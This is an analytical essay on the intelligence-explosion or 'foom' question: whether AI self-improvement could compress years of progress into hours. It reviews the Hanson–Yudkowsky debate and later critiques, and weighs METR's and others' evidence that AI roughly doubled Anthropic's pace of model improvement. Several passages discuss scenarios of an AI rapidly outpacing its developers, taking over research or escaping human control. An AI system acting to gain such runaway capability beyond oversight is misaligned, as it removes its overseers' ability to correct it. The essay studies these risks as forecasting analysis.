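There must be a limit to what software can do on given hardware, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like a human expert. Davidson and Houlden try to work out how far away that limit is. They estimate that a person's brain does about 10^24 operations while growing up and learning, and assume that training an AI able to take over research will need about 10^28. Training could therefore become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning.

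The human brain's efficiency is probably not the limit either. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if it takes in one a second. By the rules developers use for language models, that is far too little data for a network of its size, and a smaller network with more data could learn as much with much less computation. AI can also learn from better material than people do, and it isn't limited by the brain's slow signals and restricted wiring.

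Davidson and Houlden add up such factors to estimate that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient after AI takes over the research. They admit that this involves much guesswork. The largest recorded gain they mention is about a hundredfold in three years.

Ord lists several limits that an AI might reach sooner. Even the best possible neural network may be far from the best possible design for a mind, and silicon chips may be far from the best possible hardware. Training data may lack knowledge that people have never written down. The AI that starts the process may also have weaknesses that stop it from getting further. Some questions can't be answered quickly by even the most intelligent AI, because the answer depends on an experiment or on events too chaotic to predict.

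The room for improvement that Davidson and Houlden estimate equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. An AI that compressed each year into an hour would exhaust it in 6 to 16 hours. To improve further, it would need more or better chips, or a kind of AI with higher limits.

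## Objections to the argument as a whole

Whatever they think of the individual premises, some critics doubt the overall scenario, in which a program improves itself and outpaces its developers. The longest exchange on this is the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which was mostly about where innovation comes from.

### Many small innovations

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. It keeps the best versions for its own tool-makers, so each round of tools speeds up the next, until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson accepted that tools can improve one another like this. But such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted at most three in human history that changed the growth rate of the world economy.

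Hanson's real-life example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking and working. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. If a head start in such tools were enough for runaway improvement, the team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because a useful tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who make and use tools.

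Hanson thought minds improve in the same way, and compared them to cities. New York works well because people got many details right. Nobody could design a far better city from theory and build it in the desert, because nobody understands enough of the interdependent parts to redesign them all at once.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools left the most important part of the work unchanged. A word processor makes it easier to move text around, but the writer still has to think of something to say. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much effort goes into using a typewriter, an expected gain of 20% becomes 2%. His team also depended on technology that other people developed. If a company produces only 1% of the advances it relies on, raising its productivity by 50% speeds up its progress by just 0.5%.

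Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking would differ from natural selection, which shaped animals for hundreds of millions of years while the animals hardly ever changed how it worked. An AI that designed a better way to store memories could install it in itself and use it for the next piece of research. He thought the AI's progress was unlikely to fall between stalling and exploding, because that would require the returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

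This explains Engelbart's failure well, but it is a weaker argument for an explosion. Hanson pointed out that dozens of factors in an economy speed one another up, yet the overall result has usually been steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model with two such factors and no diminishing returns will easily grow to infinity. The later estimates of returns to AI research also lie close to the border between speeding up and slowing down, an outcome Yudkowsky considered unlikely.

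### Clever design or accumulated knowledge

In a live debate in 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson thought it was mainly content, meaning a huge stock of knowledge, routines and strategies, while Yudkowsky thought it was mainly architecture, the basic design that lets a mind learn. Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people and know some things that people don't, but don't outperform people in any branch of science. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to build a mind.

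In notes on its discussion with Hanson, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016) suggested a way to combine the two views. A few insights might not directly make an AI good at many things, but they might let it learn very quickly how to improve at them. A small set of learning algorithms could then produce a very complicated AI.

Language models fit this description well. Their training code is short compared with what they learn, so researchers didn't have to work out the contents of a mind piece by piece. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, lists Cyc's prospects among the questions that are now fairly easy to settle. Yudkowsky had dismissed Cyc, the project to enter knowledge into a computer by hand, while Hanson had defended it. The successful systems learned their knowledge instead of having it entered by hand.

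But most of that knowledge came from text that millions of people had written over centuries, which supports Hanson's view of how much content matters. The need for content also affects how fast an AI can improve itself. It can read existing knowledge at machine speed, but any small insights that its users and developers have yet to discover will arrive at a human pace if they come from people using the software.

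### A few large companies

Hanson mainly objected to the idea of a "local" explosion, in which one project overtakes everyone else. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a description of the typical scenario, in which a small team with tiny resources by world standards finds one big innovation in software architecture, applies it to its AI, and then improves very quickly. In 2011 Hanson compared this to Captain Nemo inventing the submarine and much else with a handful of people on an island. He still thought Yudkowsky had a small chance of being right, and that somebody should work on it.

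AI development today differs from what either man described. A few companies train the most capable models and keep many of their methods secret, so innovation is less widely spread than Hanson assumed. But those companies employ thousands of people and run enormous numbers of chips, which makes them very different from what Hanson called a "brain in a box in a basement". Companies behind the leaders can also copy what already works.

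By Yudkowsky's own arithmetic, self-improvement is more plausible when an AI company produces more of the progress it uses. If the company produces half of it, a 50% rise in its productivity speeds up its progress by 25%, compared with 0.5% if it produces 1%. By the same arithmetic, a company that buys its chips from others can't speed up all of its progress by improving its own software.

Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the word "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Hanson's extrapolation from earlier jumps in growth implied a world economy that doubled about once a month. It now doubles in roughly 15 to 20 years, so growth would be about 200 times as fast. This is a forecast for the whole economy, not for AI development, but it shows that innovation need not be slow when it is widely shared rather than local. Even so, a 200-fold speed-up is more than 40 times too small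 to compress a year into an hour.

Hanson's extrapolation rests on only three cases: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts the trend but asks what rule of inference justifies continuing it. It also quotes a later post in which Hanson expected the next transition to take roughly a decade. The criticism is fair, though Yudkowsky's forecast had no better precedents.

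### How fast Yudkowsky's explosion had to be

In one of his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky defined "fast" as a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Hanson took him to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week. Hanson estimated that this would require growth of more than 20 orders of magnitude, or 60 doublings, which is one doubling every 2.8 hours. He said this was far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would estimate.

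Yudkowsky answered that an improvement of 20 orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end. He expected developers to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point. It would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could build molecular machines, and by more after that. The next day he wrote that an explosion lasting two years would still support his core argument.

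Yudkowsky added that a week has no special meaning for a computer. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, and he saw no reason for an AI's development to match a human sense of time. This is a sound reason not to assume that progress will keep to a human pace, but it doesn't favour a timescale of hours over one of years. If an AI made 50 years of progress in his two-year scenario, the speed-up would be 25-fold. That would be enough to support his warning that people could lose control, but far too little to turn years into hours.

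Scientists spend most of their mental effort on false leads, bad ideas and distractions. Yudkowsky thought that avoiding this waste would speed up the thinking part of research by at least a factor of 1,000, so that a year of thinking would take less than nine hours. Hanson replied that someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Many false leads also look false only after somebody has tested them, so an AI would have to predict the results of experiments to avoid them.

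### One machine or a scientific community

Another objection is that past attempts have failed. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes what AI researchers called the "bootstrap fallacy", the belief that a program could keep learning and improving itself indefinitely. Researchers had tried to build such programs for half a century, and every one had stopped improving, though EURISKO came closer than most. Systems that learned from experience could learn only within a set area, while more general systems needed people to program in what they "learned".

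The objection also has a theoretical version. Any learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some explanations to others, because the same data always fit many explanations. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and a weak one makes it general but impractically slow. If every usable learner has a strong bias, each has a limited range and will eventually get stuck.

Hall reports these arguments but doesn't think they apply to every possible machine. Past programs may have been below the level at which open-ended improvement begins. Chimpanzees will never build an AI, however long they work on it, but it doesn't follow that people can't. One scientist can get stuck with the wrong bias, but others start from different assumptions. Hall's example is Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. The scientific community keeps finding new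 ways to think, and Hall sees no upper limit to what it can learn.

Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but that one AI of average human ability would not be enough to achieve it. Developers would first need AIs as good as research scientists, and then a community of them. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower than people feared.

Software can be copied, so a community of AI scientists could exist within days of the first one. This would remove most of the delay that Hall expected from needing many of them.

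However, copying doesn't supply the variety that makes Hall's community work. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that today's AI agents run as many copies of the same trained model. A thousand copies may all share the same mistaken assumption. A company could give the copies different instructions or information, or mix models from several makers. This would probably help, but a model with a really different bias may need different training, which takes time.

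Hall's forecasts have a mixed record. He expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. Instead, programming was one of the first skilled jobs AI learned to do well. This removes one of his reasons for expecting a slow takeoff and makes the argument from self-debugging more relevant than it seemed in 2007.

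He also accepted a large speed-up from hardware alone. He calculated that if Moore's law continued for ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast as a person on machines of the same cost. It could write a book in two or three hours and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. A year's thinking would take less than nine hours, without any self-improvement. But this would come after a decade of progress in chips, and it depends on faster chips speeding up each line of thought, whereas in recent decades chips have improved mainly by doing more things at once.

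### Intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet objected in 2017 that intelligence depends on its environment. A person's abilities come from language, books, tools and colleagues as well as from a brain. On this view, an AI can't become much more capable by improving its own program while everything around it stays the same. Chollet also argued that recursive systems have grown steadily rather than explosively. In science, for example, discoveries lead to better instruments and methods for making more discoveries, but progress has been steady.

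Hanson similarly argued in 2011 that if somebody improved the brains of a group of people and left them in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has so much accumulated knowledge and equipment.

Yudkowsky's side of the debate has a good reply to both parts of the objection. Chimpanzees can live among people and still can't learn physics, so a rich environment is useless to a mind that can't use it. And people have advanced science steadily by improving their tools while their brains stayed nearly the same, so that record doesn't show what would happen if the minds themselves improved.

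For an AI that works on software, much of the relevant environment is also unusually fast, because it consists of code, documents and tests that the AI can read or change within seconds. An isolated group in a forest is a poor comparison for an AI connected to the internet and a data centre. The objection is stronger when the AI has to wait for something outside the computer, such as a new chip or a customer's experience with a product, although a more intelligent AI might need fewer such things.

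The record of science is therefore weak evidence against any acceleration, since it lacks the feature that is supposed to cause one. It is stronger evidence against development time falling immediately from years to hours, because science has included many feedback loops, and the delays in each have limited the others.

### How much argument explosive growth needs

Some philosophers object that the assumptions about growth need much more support than they usually get. They examine the claim that AI will gain the ability to improve its own intelligence, that its growth will then accelerate, and that the acceleration will last until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Evidence that AI can improve itself supports only the first part of this claim. To become 1,000 times as capable, by whatever measure, a system has to double its capability about ten times, and success in the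 first two doublings doesn't guarantee the other eight.

Hanson said much the same in 2008. When people asked him to return to the core of Yudkowsky's argument, he answered that "there's just not much there". Yudkowsky had compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which turns steady growth into exponential growth, but admitted that such equations could not really describe a self-improving AI. They showed only why the future might not continue past trends.

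Hall replies that theory sets no fixed ceiling on learning machines. He cites Solomonoff's theory of induction, which in principle finds any regularity in any sequence of data. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but there seems to be no barrier to better and better approximations. Hall takes this to rule out a proof that learning machines must stop at some particular level. He calls the result only suggestive, and it does not show how long each better approximation would take to find.

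A stronger reply is that researchers have since stated their growth assumptions and tested how much their results depend on them. Forethought's simulations, for example, include diminishing returns and a limit to what software can achieve, and still produce a sizeable chance of acceleration. Critics can now dispute particular numbers, which was hardly possible in 2008. The complaint is therefore a much weaker objection to taking any software intelligence explosion seriously. It remains a strong objection to the claim that AI could compress years of development into hours, because the simulations rarely produce anything so fast, and only under extremely favourable assumptions.

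### What counts as the self

Salvaggio questions the "self" in recursive self-improvement. A model may write the code for its successor, but people choose the goals, companies provide the chips, and the training data come from many sources. He cites a recent technical paper's point that every self-improvement loop relies on a signal that stands in for a person's judgement. For code and mathematics, that signal can be an automatic check of the answer. He argues that training on such checks explains much of AI's recent progress in those fields, so this progress doesn't imply that models are advancing in the other skills they would need to improve themselves.

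He describes a study that tested some of those other skills. Researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference. The agents had to design an experiment, run it and evaluate the results without seeing the papers, and the human researchers then graded the work. The agents could build the software for the experiments, but otherwise did very badly. They didn't use feedback well, and they kept following approaches that had clearly failed.

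Salvaggio acknowledges the obvious answer that the study tested existing models, which nobody claims can already improve themselves without help. The weaknesses may disappear, as earlier ones have. People can also make up for them by choosing the hypotheses and telling the agents when to start again. A company with human managers and AI programmers can still improve its AI, and use the better AI to improve the next one.

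If the self that improves is the whole company, the claim about speed changes. A single program with its tests can run the improvement loop at machine speed, but such loops have so far produced limited gains. A company with its staff, data and chips has produced much more capable models, but each round includes human decisions and long training runs. The argument for compressing years into hours depends on getting the company's large gains at the program's speed. That would require the program to do nearly everything the rest of the company does, without waiting.

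### What experts said about hours and days

In 2011 a LessWrong user called XiXiDu emailed AI experts about the risks of AI and published their answers. XiXiDu asked Jürgen Schmidhuber how probable it was that an AI at or below human level would modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours or days. Schmidhuber answered "High for the next few decades", mostly because some of his own group's work seemed to be "almost there", and gave the Gödel machine as an example (XiXiDu, 2011, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*).

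Daniel Burfoot, another person on XiXiDu's list, gave numbers in the comments. He assumed a human-level AI running on a supercomputer with an internet connection, and estimated the chance that it would lead to superhuman intelligence:

| Time allowed | Burfoot's estimate |
|---|---|
| Hours | 0.01% |
| Days | 0.1% |
| Years | 3% |

Burfoot thought recursive self-improvement was 300 times as likely to take years as hours, but he did not expect it on either timescale. His reason, similar to Chollet's later objection, was that capability is not simply intelligence multiplied by computing power, because human capability also depends on culture, vision and skilful hands.

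Neither of these 2011 opinions is a good guide to the true probability. Schmidhuber was judging the prospects of his own invention. Carl Shulman, who also took part in the 2008 debate, suggested in the comments that researchers tend to think either that their own approach will succeed within a few decades or that no approach will for a very long time.

Burfoot underestimated the pace of progress in at least one case. He called a program that could generate pictures of Manhattan streets realistic enough to fool people "impossibly distant", but image generators can now do this. He also gave human-level AI only a 50% chance of arriving by 2150, because he expected a fundamental innovation about once every 25 years. Paul Christiano asked him why that rate should stay constant when the number of people working on hard technical problems was growing exponentially.

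In more recent forecasts, AI automates research much sooner, but the rest of the process doesn't necessarily take only hours. Salvaggio reports that in November 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of months away, and that AI would match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030. If the first step happened in early 2027, the forecast would leave up to about three years for the second.

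## How far AI has sped up AI development inside companies

AI companies already use AI to build their next models, so researchers can compare forecasts of rapid self-improvement with what has happened so far. The figures companies quote most often overstate the speed-up the most.

### Code and staff estimates

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own programs. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. But this share doesn't measure speed. If engineers write as much code as before and Claude adds four rarely used lines for each of theirs, Claude's share is 80%, but the engineers' own work goes no faster. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code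 of very low value.

The typical Anthropic engineer also added 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it doesn't measure the quality of the code. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that 8 times the code would give about 2.8 times a researcher's total output, if researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps them with nothing else. This uses a formula of the same kind as Greenblatt's, in which output is code^0.5 × other work^0.5. The result hardly changes if code and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other.

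Kwa first counted each new line of code as worth as much as an old one. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the true figure is 1.83, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. Kwa estimates that output grew by a factor of 1.84 to 2.08 after also allowing for AI being less help with the most important code. Some of the new code is also barely useful, such as a tool METR staff built to diagram how a project's tasks depend on one another.

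Kwa still considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. Lines of code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in spring 2026. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, so wordier code probably explains little of that rise.

In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Greenblatt at Redwood Research, a factor of 4, taken literally, would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as having all its technical employees work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. This measure, called labour uplift, is how many times faster people would have to work to get the same benefit that AI gives them. Greenblatt thought an uplift of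 4 very unlikely.

METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of its questions. The March poll had a larger sample, but staff still had to estimate how much they would have done without AI, and people can be badly wrong about that.

### Feeling faster

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

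The trial is poor evidence of how much AI helps developers now, because the models were much weaker and some of the developers had little practice with them. It is much better evidence of how well developers judge AI's effect on their own work. Their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points, and they thought AI had helped when it hadn't. By 2026, METR could no longer measure the effect with a randomised trial, because developers preferred to use AI. That suggests AI had become more useful, though the developers in the first trial had also believed that it helped them.

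METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more their work was worth with AI). The two differ because people take on different tasks once AI makes them quick to do. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive data display in a fraction of the usual time, even though the project hardly needs one. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the value question.

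Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed on at least two questions that AI made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR was able to review the finished work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may not be typical.

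### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct attempt to measure how fast the models themselves improve, which none of these figures does. Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR relies on donations and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

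METR saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and data on training, staff numbers and AI use. It did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse requests and remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's remark that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

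The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was also rather slow, which makes the later rise look steeper.

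When METR included other developers' models, the factor fell to 1.4. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. I don't think we can tell from the published data which is right.

With so few models, the shape of the curve is also open to dispute. The public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared, with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models are evidence against this, and that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

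METR based its overall judgement partly on the evidence that Anthropic removed. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the conclusion.

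The factor of 2 applies only to well-specified tasks. Naam argues that the length of task AI could do in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. If Anthropic's experience is similar, its models may have improved less at the messier parts of AI research.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they try far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

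So far AI has mostly sped up people's research instead of replacing it. METR said that AI systems had not yet done major, high-impact training tasks on their own, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders cannot check which bottlenecks METR considered.

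Anthropic's safety policy treats AI doubling the pace of its research as a threshold. Brinsa reports that in August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. METR read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and used one of its indicators to calculate a speedup factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

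### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version.

A model's ability depends on how much compute goes into training it and how efficiently the training methods use that compute, which researchers work to improve. Since training compute did not grow faster than before, better methods have to account for the whole acceleration. If larger training runs normally provide a third of all progress, as Greenblatt estimates, better methods provide the other two thirds. To double total progress, better methods must then provide five thirds of the old total, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If the two normally contribute equally, better methods must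 provide 3 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and how much of it comes from AI.

Better methods depend in turn on labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so if compute stays fixed, the pace of research rises with the square root of labour. Making research 2 to 3 times as fast would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour.

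Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements faster. Before AI helped much, Anthropic kept its pace steady by hiring more people and buying more chips each year. To hold a doubled pace, it needs labour to grow faster than before. Cotra assumes that its human workforce is growing at much the same rate as before, so the contribution from AI must keep rising. She estimates that after several months at that pace, the uplift may have to be about 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

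Cotra describes an uplift of 10 as a time warp in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Their chips still run at normal speed, so ten times the labour only doubles the pace of progress.

In October, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. However, they answered with emoji reactions to informal polls on the company's messaging system, and METR gave the result little weight. The median answer to the March poll was 4, which Anthropic thought was too high, and Kwa's estimate for the spring was about 2.5. Going from there to 10 by October would mean a fourfold rise in about half a year, which is possible with much better models but would be very steep.

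### How much of it was compute

In the second step of the calculation, Cotra assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli argued on 28 November that it probably grew faster. If AI lets researchers test ten ideas in the time one used to take, extra chips to run those tests become more valuable, so a sensible company will provide more.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If AI multiplies labour by *K*, and the price per chip stays the same however much compute the company uses, the company gets the most for its money by multiplying research compute by *K* too. Progress then speeds up by a factor of *K*, with 55% of the effect coming from labour and 45% from compute (measured in logarithms so that the two parts add up). METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions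 gives 44% to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for everything else.

This is consistent with METR's report, which rules out faster growth in compute for training runs but not in compute for research. METR also expects no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the following year, which makes more sense if Anthropic can keep adding chips.

The weakest assumption is that extra compute always costs the same. Anthropic has to buy it or take it from training runs and paying customers, and both may become more expensive as it uses more compute. Tadepalli calculates that AI would account for 80% of the joint effect of labour and compute if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold each time the amount used doubled. AI's share would also be 80% if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal increase in research compute, but Tadepalli would be shocked if a leading AI company were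 that slow to move its chips.

Part of this disagreement is about what to count as AI's effect. If Anthropic added chips to research only because AI had made them more useful, then the acceleration from those chips also depended on AI, and METR could reasonably count it as an effect of AI. But the distinction matters for how fast self-improvement can get, because a company can't double its research chips as quickly as an AI can rewrite code. If AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration, AI alone would have brought Anthropic to only about 1.4 times its old pace.

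Tadepalli's argument also changes Cotra's result. The table applies Tadepalli's argument and Cotra's method to METR's central estimate and to factors of 1.3 and 3, which would not have surprised METR. The calculations assume that larger training runs normally provide a third of progress, that labour and research compute matter equally, and that AI caused the whole acceleration. They leave out Cotra's last step, which allows for ideas getting harder to find.

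| Overall pace | Pace of research on better methods | Labour uplift needed if research compute stays on its old trend | Labour uplift needed if research compute rises in step with labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 16 | 4 |

If research compute rises in step, an uplift of only 2.5 is enough to double the pace, the same uplift Kwa estimated from lines of code. The agreement may be a coincidence, since Kwa's figure is for the spring and METR's is for the year to October. Still, METR's main finding doesn't require a tenfold uplift. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing how its research compute has grown since October 2025.

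### From a factor of 2 to a factor of 8,760

At twice the old pace, a year of progress takes six months. For it to take an hour, progress would have to be another 4,380 times as fast. Starting from METR's factor of 3, it would have to be another 2,920 times as fast. Starting from the staff's factor of 12, which describes their own work and not the progress of the models, it would have to be another 730 times as fast.

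This gap shows that AI does not yet compress years into hours. It could still do so later, because a process that speeds itself up can be slow for most of its history. Suppose that Anthropic's pace doubles each time it completes two years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate. At a factor of 2, the first two years' worth takes 12 months, which is what METR found. The next takes six months at a factor of 4, and the one after that takes three months at a factor of 8. After 13 periods, just under two years from the start, the factor is above 8,760, the number of hours in a year, so a year's worth of progress takes less than an hour. Measuring only the first period would give the same result if the pace stayed at 2 permanently.

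Some people who follow the field expect the pace to keep rising. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

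These extrapolations assume that the trend continues, and METR's published data cannot show whether it will. The data fit either a single change of pace in October 2025 or a jump followed by a smaller change. To show that the pace is still rising, METR would need to see a second increase on top of the first. Even if the pace kept rising, the example of 13 doublings would require Anthropic to fit all the training and experiments for two years of progress into the last period, which lasts about two hours.

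The early part of the example is easier to test. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's index now rises about 29 points a year. If the pace doubled again, as in the example, the index would rise about 30 points between October 2026 and April 2027, compared with about 15 at the current pace.
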